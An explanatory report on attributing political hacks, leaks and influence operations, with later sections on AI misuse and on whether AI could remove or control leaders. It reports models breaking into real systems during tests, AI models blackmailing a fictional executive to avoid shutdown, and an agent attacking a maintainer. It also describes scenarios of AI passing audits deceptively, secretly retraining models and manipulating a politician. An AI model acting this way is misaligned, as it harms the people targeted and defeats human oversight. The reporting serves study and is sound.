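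The delay is a poor measure of how long it took to find the evidence. Most of the public clues were available by mid-2018, and Jeangène Vilmer calls attribution "ultimately, a political decision". According to the Kyiv Independent's *France accuses Russia of escalating cyberattacks since 2021*, the ministry explained that it wanted to keep the public informed at a time of domestic political uncertainty and war in Ukraine.

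### Influence operations exposed by leaks

In 2026 leaks exposed two Russian influence operations from the inside. In November hackers published files from the devices of John Mark Dougan, a former US sheriff's deputy who had moved to Russia. Dougan was a central figure in Storm-1516, an operation that used fake news websites, manipulated videos and a network of influencers against elections in Germany and other targets.

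Journalists had already identified Dougan, and the EU had sanctioned him in 2025. The files added evidence about his funding and instructions. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026) reports that a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, financed his work. In 2022 and 2023, an associate regularly sent him proof of payment for the running of his fake websites. Earlier media reports had placed this associate in the GRU's Unit 29155, which handles sabotage and political influence.

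*Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) describes a typical request from May 2022, when the same associate asked Dougan to share two posts about supposedly sinister American-backed laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia. One of the posts came from a channel with fewer than 1,000 subscribers. Dougan complied immediately. He earned almost nothing for his work, and a friend had to lend him money so that his bank balance would satisfy the immigration office.

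Dougan also claimed to have been Guccifer 2.0, but the indictment gives good reason to disbelieve him. A confession alone is poor evidence because some people want credit for operations they had nothing to do with.

The second operation, Politology, began as the influence branch of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. In February 2026 a group of news outlets reported on 74 of its documents, which showed that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had taken it over and was running campaigns in Africa and Latin America. INPACT's *Breached* (2026) draws on hundreds of newer documents and finds that Politology has since expanded to Europe, the Middle East and India.

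One of the newer documents is Politology's own attempt to work out who was behind the investigations. In March its security staff concluded that a single team or intelligence service from Ukraine, France or the United States must be responsible, but they could not tell which. They also blamed the breach for accusations against their people in Argentina, Angola and the Dominican Republic. In July 2026 an Angolan court convicted two operatives associated with the network.

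Internal files are much better evidence of who paid for an operation and who gave the instructions than of what it achieved. INPACT found, for example, that Politology tended to exaggerate its results to its superiors in Moscow. Investigators also have to consider that whoever leaked the files may have left some out.

Leaks can also identify people who might carry out future operations. DomainTools Investigations' *University Leak Exposes Russia's Military Cyber Training Pipeline* describes records from a Moscow university department that trained about 250 students for military intelligence and cyber work. Investigators can compare the names in such records with a name they find elsewhere, such as Roshka's, although the records can't show that a graduate took part in a particular hack.

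### Genuine documents from an unknown source

Who released a document and whether it is genuine are separate questions. In October 2020, three weeks before the US presidential election, the New York Post published emails from a laptop that Joe Biden's son Hunter had apparently left at a repair shop in Delaware. The shop's owner had given a copy of the drive to a lawyer for Rudy Giuliani, who was working for Donald Trump.

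Five days later, 51 former intelligence officials signed a public letter saying the story had "all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation". They added that they had no evidence of Russian involvement. Twitter had already blocked links to the story for about two days, and Facebook had limited its spread.

No public evidence of a Russian role has emerged since. In 2022 two experts working for The Washington Post verified almost 22,000 emails on a copy of the laptop's drive, though they could not verify most of its contents. They relied on cryptographic signatures that email providers attach to messages, which show whether anyone has changed the text. In 2024 federal prosecutors used the laptop as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial on gun charges.

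The former officials suspected Russia because it had released genuine emails before the previous election and had reasons to do so again. But an American opponent with a damaging laptop would also have released it just before the vote, so the timing did little to show who was responsible. Many people also took the word "Russian" to mean that the emails were fake, though they could have been genuine even if Russia had been involved.

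The two questions were easier to separate in a leak from Russia's election commission in September 2026. Two days before voting began for the lower house of parliament, an anonymous group called CikLeak said it had broken into the systems of the commission and its contractors. It gave internal documents and staff messages to the Russian outlet Important Stories, which confirmed that the documents were genuine, according to Meduza's *Days before Russia's State Duma elections* (2026). When Important Stories called one contractor's director, he did not know about the breach.

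*Hackers claim breach of Russian election systems days before parliamentary vote* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that it was unclear how far the hackers had got or whether they had reached the vote-counting systems. CikLeak, which claimed the breach, said it wanted to expose ways the authorities could manipulate results. Ukraine's military intelligence is an obvious suspect because it had admitted attacking Russia's online voting system in 2024, but the only evidence against it so far is motive and precedent. Russian activists or a disgruntled employee could also be responsible.

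### Romania's annulled election

In Romania, officials and journalists disagreed about who had paid for a campaign that helped Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, win the first round of the 2024 presidential election. He was polling below 1% at the start of November, according to a declassified document from Romania's domestic intelligence service, the SRI (2024). He reached 10.6% just before the vote and received 22.94% in the first round on 24 November. The SRI attributed his rise to a coordinated campaign on TikTok.

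A declassified document from the Romanian Interior Ministry describes about 130 TikTok accounts that spread videos under shared hashtags, including one meaning "balance and verticality". Influencers followed a script about the qualities a president should have, and most did not label the videos as advertising. Officials compared this campaign to an earlier Russian one in Ukraine. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

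Later that month the Romanian outlet Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced the money for these videos to the National Liberal Party, a pro-European party with its own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă. The videos did not name a candidate, and commenters filled in Georgescu's name, according to Euronews (2024). The campaign got 2.4 million views.

There are at least three possible explanations. The Liberals may have paid for a vague campaign that backfired, they may have deliberately helped Georgescu to hurt a rival, or someone may have hijacked the campaign. Kensington Communication, the agency that ran the campaign, supports the third explanation. According to SpotMedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*, the agency said that its hashtag had been "balance and sincerity" and that someone changed it on FameUp, the platform used to hire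 the influencers. The agency filed a criminal complaint. *Doi ani de la alegerile anulate* (Neag and Cristea, 2026) reports that prosecutors were still working on the case two years later.

Some journalists then went too far in clearing Russia. In *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals*, Cenusa (2024) wrote that the tax investigation had "exonerated the Kremlin", but the investigation had only traced the money behind one set of videos. EDMO (2025) lists $381,000 in payments through FameUp and other funders, while Georgescu had declared spending nothing. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) found that Telegram channels helped coordinate his supporters.

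The evidence for a Russian role is still hard to judge. In mid-2025 VSquare wrote that nobody had yet proved it. That September, Romania's prosecutor general said that Russia had waged a large-scale hybrid war around the election with bots and trolls, according to Romania Insider's *Romania's cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). Russia could have done this even if the Liberals paid for some of the videos, so investigators have to attribute each part of such a campaign separately.

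The court may not have needed to know who was responsible. In November 2026 President Nicușor Dan said that it had annulled the election because of opaque funding and promotion, not Russian influence, according to *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale* (Nitu, 2026). The president's office listed three grounds: hidden funding and opaque use of algorithms, unlabelled advertising, and Georgescu's claim to have spent nothing. The office conceded that the evidence was incomplete when the court ruled but said that later checks had confirmed it, according to *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report* (Rachieru, 2026). Many reports at the time of the ruling, however, had given Russian interference as the reason.

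### Whether exposure changes the outcome

Most official accusations come too late to affect the vote concerned:

| Operation | When officials acted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| US election, 2016 | Accused Russia a month before the vote, named officers 20 months after it | Sanctions and criminal charges |
| French election, 2017 | Named the GRU almost eight years after the vote | Public condemnation |
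| German election, 2025 (Storm-1516) | Summoned Russia's ambassador about ten months after the vote | EU sanctions on Dougan and others |
| Romanian election, 2024 | Annulled the vote 12 days after the first round, with the sponsor still in dispute | New election |

Even an early accusation may not weaken a genuine leak. The US government publicly accused Russia on 7 October 2016, the day WikiLeaks began releasing John Podesta's emails, and newspapers covered the emails for another month. Voters who knew where the emails came from could still object to what Clinton had told the banks. When prosecutors announced the charges in 2018, Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the charges did not allege any effect on the election result, according to VOA (2018).

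Exposure should do more damage to an operation that depends on a false identity than to one that leaks real documents. Readers may still care about a real email after learning that a spy stole it, but they have little reason to trust a local news site after learning that Dougan invented it.

A Romanian court could annul the election on the evidence, but it couldn't change what Georgescu's voters wanted. The authorities barred him from the new election in May 2025, and many of his voters supported another far-right candidate, George Simion. Simion lost the run-off to Dan, as DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova's Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025) recounts, after winning about 41% in the first round. His first-round result looks like a backlash against the court, but the backlash may have added only about four points, because Simion and Georgescu had together won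 about 37% in the annulled first round.

Exposure matters most to an actor that wants lasting control, because it has to stay hidden for years. If investigators had a 15% chance of exposing an operation in any given year, it would have about a 99% chance of staying hidden for the last month of a campaign, but only a 27% chance of staying hidden for eight years. The 15% figure is invented, and the Stasi's bribe in Bonn stayed secret for more than eight years. A leak that removes a leader can succeed even if everyone learns a year later who was behind it. But a human proxy who is still in office when the operation is exposed could face an investigation or a revolt by former allies.

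### If the actor is an AI

Investigators looking for an AI system that acted on its own would lack some of their best evidence, because the system would have no salary, military rank or colleague who might defect. They would also learn less from language mistakes and working hours, since an AI can write fluently in many languages and work around the clock. They would have no obvious motive to start from either. In the French case, by contrast, Moscow's preference for Macron's opponent, Marine Le Pen, made a Russian operation more plausible before anyone looked at the files.

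Investigators could blame the wrong party if they start out thinking that an AI is very unlikely to have acted alone. Suppose they initially put the probability at 1%. A clue that is ten times as likely if an AI acted alone as if it didn't would raise that to only about 9%. They would probably still suspect a government, and might punish one that was not involved. A guilty government could also claim that its AI had acted without orders.

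An AI leaves other kinds of evidence, though. It runs on computers that someone has to own or rent. A company that provides an AI model over the internet may keep records of accounts, payments and conversations. Those records could reveal far more than the 37 minutes of searches that helped to identify Guccifer 2.0, because they might contain the instructions as well as the drafts. Investigators could use them to learn whether a person ordered the operation, gave a vague instruction that the AI took too far, or gave no relevant instruction at all.

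When people download a model and run it on their own machines, the provider has no records of what they do with it. INPACT reports that Politology, which sees AI tools as a possible source of leaks, decided to run models on its own hardware. Politology acknowledges in its own documents that this brings other risks, including physical access to the equipment. Police can seize a computer, and hackers can break into it, as they did with Dougan's devices. Investigators would still have evidence from the victims' networks and from any payments.

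Text alone would probably not identify who was behind an operation. Even if investigators could tell which model wrote a message, millions of people may use that model. Investigators would still need to connect the message to a particular account or computer, much as US prosecutors connected Guccifer 2.0's phrases to a particular server.

The people an AI relied on would be easier to find. A human proxy has a bank account, a phone and friends who may talk, and could be arrested, as Politology's operatives were in Angola. But Jeangène Vilmer points out that some operations are so compartmentalised that participants don't know whom they ultimately work for. A proxy who had only dealt with an AI by message might sincerely but wrongly tell the police that they worked for a foreign government or a rich businessman.

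## What AI systems have been seen to do

AI systems have carried out parts of political operations, nearly always because a person told them to. Nobody has yet reported one that started such an operation on its own. Most of the public evidence comes from the companies that make the models, mainly OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude). *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) uses threat reports from technology companies and independent monitors to trace how foreign adversaries are changing their tactics.

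The companies can read what an operator typed, which outside investigators rarely can. But they don't see how people use privately run models, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable ones, not as typical misuse.

### Obtaining material

In spring 2026, one French-speaking hacker used Claude to attack European political parties, news outlets and think tanks. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacker had broken into at least 14. The stolen databases totaled between 12 and 26 gigabytes, compared with about nine gigabytes from Macron's campaign in 2017. The stolen data included party member and donor records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform that revealed people's political opinions.

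AI agents scouted the networks, reviewed code and checked one another's findings. The hacker ran them with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so those customers paid for the usage. According to Anthropic, a campaign like this would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier.

The hacker then prepared a leak site and built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could look up supporters of the targeted political movement by name. This seriously violated ordinary people's privacy, but it doesn't seem to have produced a scandal about any party's leaders. Like Guacamaya, the hacker had plenty of material but apparently no short excerpt that a rival party could use.

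Anthropic described a Russian espionage operation that targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials and copied email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it escaped detection. People still made the decisions they cared about most, such as whom to attack and what to do with the results.

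In four other cases, the AI attacked real organisations that nobody had meant it to attack. Claude models were doing security exercises that required breaking into a fictional target. They were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open, and they broke into real outside systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of these incidents in July, and the company found the fourth in August. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to get into a security company's database.

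Anthropic at first thought the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had been too ready to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and reckless in pursuing the exercise. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what had happened. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

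Other testers have had similar problems. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case where the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. These incidents show that a model can break into real systems without a person choosing the victim. In the four incidents that Anthropic studied, the models were trying to complete an exercise rather than find secrets to publish.

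### Choosing what to take and whom to approach

In a criminal case from July 2025, a hacker used AI to judge the value of stolen files. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how the hacker used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and extort them. The hacker threatened to publish the files instead of locking them, the usual ransomware method, according to The Hacker News (2025). The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, The Japan Times (2025) reported.

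Claude helped decide which files to copy and how to word the threats. It also analysed victims' financial records to work out how much to demand (Security Boulevard, *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks*, 2025). A person directed the scheme and gave Claude standing instructions in a file that it read every session. According to OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said one person could now do what might once have taken a team of sophisticated attackers.

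Choosing files for a political leak is harder than choosing them for a ransom demand. A company's accounts give a good idea of what it can pay, but no document shows which coalition partner would leave if a particular phone call were leaked. The extortionist also had 17 victims and could learn from the early ones, while someone trying to bring down a particular prime minister may get only one attempt.

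AI has also helped with recruiting informants. Anthropic describes an operator, probably working for the Chinese state, who tried to recruit people to inform on Uyghur armed units in Syria. Claude turned messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels into profiles that noted money troubles, separation from family and political disillusionment. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted the opening messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in. Anthropic doesn't mention anyone agreeing to inform.

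An operation linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, avoided the slow work of building trust by impersonating someone people already trusted. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then used Claude to chat with the activist's contacts from a cloned account. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were being deceived. The operators also had about 52,000 messages from these conversations analysed to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

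An AI that had stolen a minister's messages could write to colleagues in the minister's style, already knowing what they had been discussing. If officials listen mostly to people they know, this would partly get around the problem. The trick would fail as soon as a colleague mentioned the conversation to the minister in person.

### Getting stories believed and reported

AI companies often measure influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One means the content stayed in one community on one platform. An operation reaches Category Four when it spreads to other media, such as radio or newspapers, and Category Five when a celebrity or politician takes up its message. Category Six is for operations that lead to a policy response or calls for violence.

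In May 2024 OpenAI reported on five influence operations that had used its models, none of which scored above Category Two (Dark Reading, *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, 2024). Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, said the operators still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it" (Michigan Public, 2024).

Some of the 2026 operations scored higher. The table combines the eight cases Anthropic rated in September with two Russian operations, one each from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

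| Operation | What AI mainly did | Main channels | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, pro-government | Wrote posts in batches of 50 | Fake accounts | One |
| French advertising agency, six continents | Wrote or rewrote news articles | About 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Turkish company in Malaysia | Built the software for fake accounts | About 1,000 accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| MEK, Iran | Impersonated people and wrote posts | The group's own media and social accounts | Two |
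| Bangladesh, pro-opposition | Invented news stories | Videos and livestreams | Three |
| Iranian state institutions | Wrote plans, manuals and posts | Social media and messaging apps | Three |
| United Arab Emirates | Wrote reports, testimony and dossiers | About 300 fake influencers and a fake charity | Three |
| Russia, "International Burke Institute" | Wrote promotional posts | Fake think tank and Telegram channels | Low Three |
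| Russia, Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, contracts and posts | FM radio station | Four |
| Russia, Latin America | Wrote reports to the operators' bosses | Fake think tank and planted stories | Five |

People chose the message in all of these operations, but some then ran with little supervision. The operator in Bangladesh, for example, had one program that requested invented stories in fixed batches and another that queued the videos for release.

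The Latin American operation had the widest reach but used AI for little of its campaign work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that it was the first operation OpenAI had rated Category Five. Its operators said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one event, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) recounts that a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban for people who admire Bandera.

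The operation relied mainly on a fake email address, real schools and an old grievance. NPR reports that the operators took credit for some events they had nothing to do with, so their internal reports may be unreliable.

The operation in the Central African Republic had a large audience because it had a radio station, which the Wagner Group had created and funded in 2017, long before anyone could use Claude to write its scripts. Anthropic found that the widest genuine reach came through state media, while most of the other content drew little or no real engagement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) similarly attributes differences in engagement mainly to other factors, such as how popular the posting accounts already were, and finds that AI-generated content alone was not decisive.

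OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, probably from China, that tried to influence American arguments about AI. One of them spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. The campaigns lacked popular accounts, and most of the posts that OpenAI found got little or no response.

### What AI changed

AI has increased how much a small group can produce. The French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for rural viewers. Google's analysts had similarly found in January 2025 that influence operations used its Gemini models for research, translation and drafting, and that the benefit was mostly productivity.

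DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that AI also gives foreign operatives cheaper ways to produce and spread deceptive messages. But audiences haven't grown in proportion. A network that produces ten times as many articles still has almost no audience if nobody links to them.

Better writing may have helped one Iranian operation reach more people. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches, and placed nearly 100 pieces in about a dozen outlets, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, but hardly anyone liked or answered them.

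Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to get these articles published a few years ago. That seems right for the articles that editors accepted. But the achievement was smaller than it sounds, because most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, and at least one article appeared in a section where anyone can post without review. A page's follower count doesn't show how many people read a particular article.

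The Russian operators in Latin America also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. Some of the fakes spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Fakes don't require a break-in, but they are easier to rebut than genuine documents.

Chatbots can also make a false story more believable by repeating it. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims to users, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who distrusts an anonymous video may trust a chatbot's answer more. The people behind the video didn't need to control the chatbots to get this help.

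Chatbots tested by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, consistently rejected well-known election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). A chatbot that reliably rejects old lies may therefore still miss new ones, which matter most in the days before an election.

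AI also gave investigators new evidence. The Latin American operation appears to be connected to Politology, the Russian organisation whose leaked files described AI tools as a possible source of leaks. That worry was justified, because the operators typed their progress reports into ChatGPT and OpenAI read them. Some of the operation's staff in Latin America did real research for a fake think tank without knowing they were working for Russians. Their case shows how easily a hidden actor could recruit people by message, though hiring a researcher is far easier than finding a president.

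### Threatening to reveal a secret

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether AI models would blackmail someone without anyone suggesting it. The researchers gave a model access to a fictional company's email and told it to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day and was having an affair.

Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. In the main comparison, these were some of the blackmail rates:

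- Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash: 96%
- OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta: 80%
- DeepSeek-R1: 79%

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the set-up, so the researchers adapted it for them. In the adapted version, o3 blackmailed the executive 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%. In other versions of the experiment, some models resorted to blackmail when they faced only a threat of replacement or only a conflict between their goals and the company's. When the researchers removed both, the models behaved well.

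The obvious objection is that the scenario was contrived, because it put the secret, the threat and the deadline in one small set of emails and left the model few harmless ways to protect its goal. Anthropic acknowledged that a model might treat the affair as a plot device it was supposed to use. A real inbox contains thousands of irrelevant messages, and a real employee could object, ask for a delay or write to someone else.

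Anthropic tried to find out whether the models behaved this way because they had recognized that the scenario was a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This suggests that the high rates didn't come from models that had recognized the test. But a model's statements about its situation aren't reliable evidence of what it would do. In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation, and clearer evidence often didn't change its actions.

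Anthropic has since reported that its Claude models from late 2025 onwards no longer blackmail the executive in this test. That is an improvement, but it's hard to know how far it extends, because the scenario had become famous by then and newer models are better at recognising tests. There seems to be no publicly known case of a model blackmailing a real person without being told to.

The experiment also ended once the model sent its threat, so it couldn't show whether an executive would have given in, let alone kept obeying for years.

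### Attacking a real person's reputation

In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the popular charting tool Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. He had rejected it because the project wanted a human to be responsible for contributions and had set this task aside for newcomers. The agent looked into his past work and published a blog post that named him in the title and accused him of prejudice and self-interest.

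The agent's owner, who stayed anonymous, later said that the agent was an experiment and that nobody had told it to write the attack. But the owner had given it a personality description that encouraged it to stand its ground. If this account is true, the owner contributed to the attack without ordering it, though outsiders can't rule out that the owner played a larger part.

The attack failed in its immediate aim of getting the code into Matplotlib, and the agent later posted an apology. But Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its post before his. The agent had used only public information about a volunteer with no scandal in his past. It would have had a much stronger story if it had used stolen messages against someone with something to hide.

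The UK AI Security Institute also reported a 2026 case in which an agent used invented identities to put pressure on a software maintainer.

### Removing, installing and controlling leaders

No company or government has reported an AI system forcing out a national leader or putting a chosen successor in office, with or without a person directing it. Some operators have used AI to try to influence elections. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude while spreading fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of September 2025, but Sandu's party kept its majority. The Turkish company in Malaysia profiled voters in all 222 constituencies, but Anthropic found no sign that its messages had reached real communities. Viktor Orbán's party, which had far more money and media than either operator, used AI-made videos and still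 lost its election.

An operation run for the United Arab Emirates targeted people with more influence than ordinary voters. Its operator used Claude to profile 18 members of the European Parliament and to write testimony about Sudan for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic couldn't confirm that the testimony or the profiles reached the people they were meant for.

AI has helped people keep control, but only those who already had power or worked for someone who did. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia, score journalists' articles and recommend whom to dismiss. A consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks. In China, a unit that collects intelligence on religious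 affairs has gone from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

These are early and partial examples of what Forethought warns about, because the work now needs fewer people's cooperation. But officials still gave the orders, backed by a police force or an army. No hidden actor has used AI to gain that position.

The table shows how far the observations cover the six steps.

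| Step | With a person directing the AI | Without an instruction to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain material | Yes, including from political parties | Break-ins to real systems during security tests, but no search for political secrets |
| Select what matters | Yes, for ransom and recruitment | In the blackmail experiment, from a small set of emails |
| Get it believed and reported | Yes, usually with a small audience | One agent's blog post, if its owner's account is true |
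| Force a removal | Not observed | Not observed |
| Install a successor | Not observed | Not observed |
| Keep control | Only for governments already in power | Not observed |

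## Scenarios and forecasts for a capable AI

Nobody has seen an AI system force out a leader, pick a successor or keep control of a country, so estimates of how well a more capable one would do depend mostly on argument. Some writers think an AI slightly better than the best humans at persuasion could gain power over a country. Others think politics would stop it. Katja Grace, who led a large survey of AI researchers, suggests that AI systems might change what people value without taking over anything.

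### Why slightly better than human might be enough

One argument for feasibility is that Lenin and Napoleon started with little power and ended up ruling large countries, so an AI somewhat better at politics than they were could presumably help someone do the same. It would back a human proxy, or more likely dozens in different parties and countries, and concentrate on those who made progress.

Luck played a large part in these careers. Lenin spent years in exile until war and revolution gave him an opening. People who make this argument reply that an AI could also wait for a crisis, and that AI may cause one by putting many people out of work. They also think proxies would be easy to find, because some users have already become so absorbed in their chatbots that they wrecked their lives for them.

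The historical examples are less useful for judging what an actor without an army could do. Napoleon was a general, and Lenin's party had armed workers and mutinous soldiers in Petrograd. An AI's proxy would have to win over armed people too, and would then need the AI less. Waiting would also be difficult, because AI companies replace their models every year or so, and a system that planned to wait ten years would have to pass its plan on to its successors without anybody noticing.

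A more modest argument is that AI will gradually improve the tools of persuasion. Human persuaders learn slowly, because they have few conversations with similar people and often never find out what worked. A system with records of millions of conversations could find that an odd sequence of questions works on only one type of person. It could also influence a minister without contacting them, by reading a trusted colleague's past messages with the minister and suggesting what the colleague should write next. But champion debaters who practised with an AI improved only a little, and people who make this argument mostly expect defences to improve as well.

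*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that the danger comes from trust more than from clever arguments. Its hypothetical example is a politician whose AI has long given good advice. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI then spends a month building a false case that a longtime adviser is disloyal. The politician sees a damning think-tank report, a flood of partly fake emails from constituents and a worrying remark from the chief of staff, without realising that the AI influenced all three. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI offers only the weakest counterarguments.

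An AI in this position would have little need to steal secrets or find a newspaper to print them, because it would already have the material and its target would already believe it. Governments are moving towards putting AI in this position. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the Grok model would operate alongside Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network.

The story pessimistically assumes, though, that the AI wants to deceive, that its copies work together, and that nobody takes precautions. It also ends with a politician distrusting an adviser, which is a much smaller effect than an AI choosing who governs. In an eight-week experiment, hidden persuasion by a chatbot barely changed people's opinions, but the participants didn't depend on the chatbot for their careers.

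### A company head who ends up in charge

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, by Alex Kastner, is a detailed scenario in which AI helps someone who is already powerful. It is set at OpenBrain, a fictional American company far ahead of its rivals.

1. In July 2027 the CEO fears that the government will push him aside. He has a version of the company's AI that never refuses a request and keeps no logs, and he asks it whether it could make the company's other models secretly loyal to him.
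2. In August he claims to be investigating spies and gets a few employees to give him extra access. With the monitoring switched off, the AI retrains the other models. Each model then passes the loyalty on to its successor.
3. The President sets up an oversight committee, but it is too late. When some members think about grabbing more power for themselves, the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks.
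4. In early 2028 the AI helps persuade the government to merge rival American projects into OpenBrain's. The rival CEOs demand an audit. The AI recognises the tests and passes them.
5. The AI writes speeches and gives advice to anyone who asks, but it does this better for the CEO. It also tilts social media feeds in his favour and occasionally sabotages his rivals. A politician close to him wins the 2028 election and makes him a special adviser, and he gradually replaces the President's other advisers with his own people.

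The CEO never stages a coup, but the AI has hidden back doors in the military's autonomous weapons and he could probably use them, so even this quiet route to power includes the option of force.

Kastner lists four assumptions for the scenario: developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, nobody can reliably check what goals a system has, one company has a commanding lead, and its CEO wants power. Kastner acknowledges some tension between the first two, because it is hard to know that you have given an AI the right goals if you can't check them.

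The AI Futures Project team's guesses at the probability that a CEO will use AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI itself doesn't take over. These figures cover every way this could happen, of which Kastner's story is only one.

A hidden AI could follow almost the same path, using a CEO as a human proxy without his knowledge. Kastner points out that until the AI turned on him, this CEO would look the same from the outside as one whose AI serves him.

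Commenting on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, one reader doubted that the AI's quiet help could multiply the CEO's odds of success by more than ten. A tenfold increase in the odds would raise a 0.1% chance of becoming dictator to about 1%, and a 1% chance to about 9%. The reader compared the AI to TikTok, which could have biased its feed a few years ago but probably couldn't have put a pro-Beijing candidate in power. But the reader put the chance of success above 50% if the AI were wildly better than humans at politics.

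Another reader objected that plenty of research covers nudging large groups, but none of it explains how an AI would get particular people to do particular things. Kastner thought an AI only as good as the best human politicians might still succeed, because it would know what everyone wanted and could coordinate its influence on them all. He also stressed that the CEO starts with power and prestige. A hidden actor that had to find an unknown politician and build their career would lack that advantage.

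### Why politics might defeat it

Attackers can usually exploit a security flaw in a computer program until somebody fixes it, but people start to react as soon as they notice something strange. If a leaked call brings down a party's leader, the party and its rivals will change how their members use their phones. Many capable people already want power, so if there were an easy way to get it, somebody would probably have used it by now, and the people who stood to lose would have learned to block it.

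*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a similar reaction to persuasion. Once people know that an AI can argue well for anything, they may become suspicious of good arguments in general. They can also refuse to change their minds, as people often do in ethics and politics even when they have no counterargument. This would protect them from manipulation but also make them ignore good advice and true warnings. MacAskill and Moorhouse still warn about "super-persuasion" and think AI could find compromising material to use as blackmail.

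In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued on evolutionary grounds that people were never easy to fool. Communication can only last if both speakers and listeners gain from it on average. If listening had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to ignore one another. Humans rely on communication far more than chimpanzees do, so they must be fairly good at judging what to accept. Mercier calls this ability open vigilance, and believes that people now reject too much true information rather than accept too much false information. For example, people who believe a false claim about vaccines have usually heard the correct version too.

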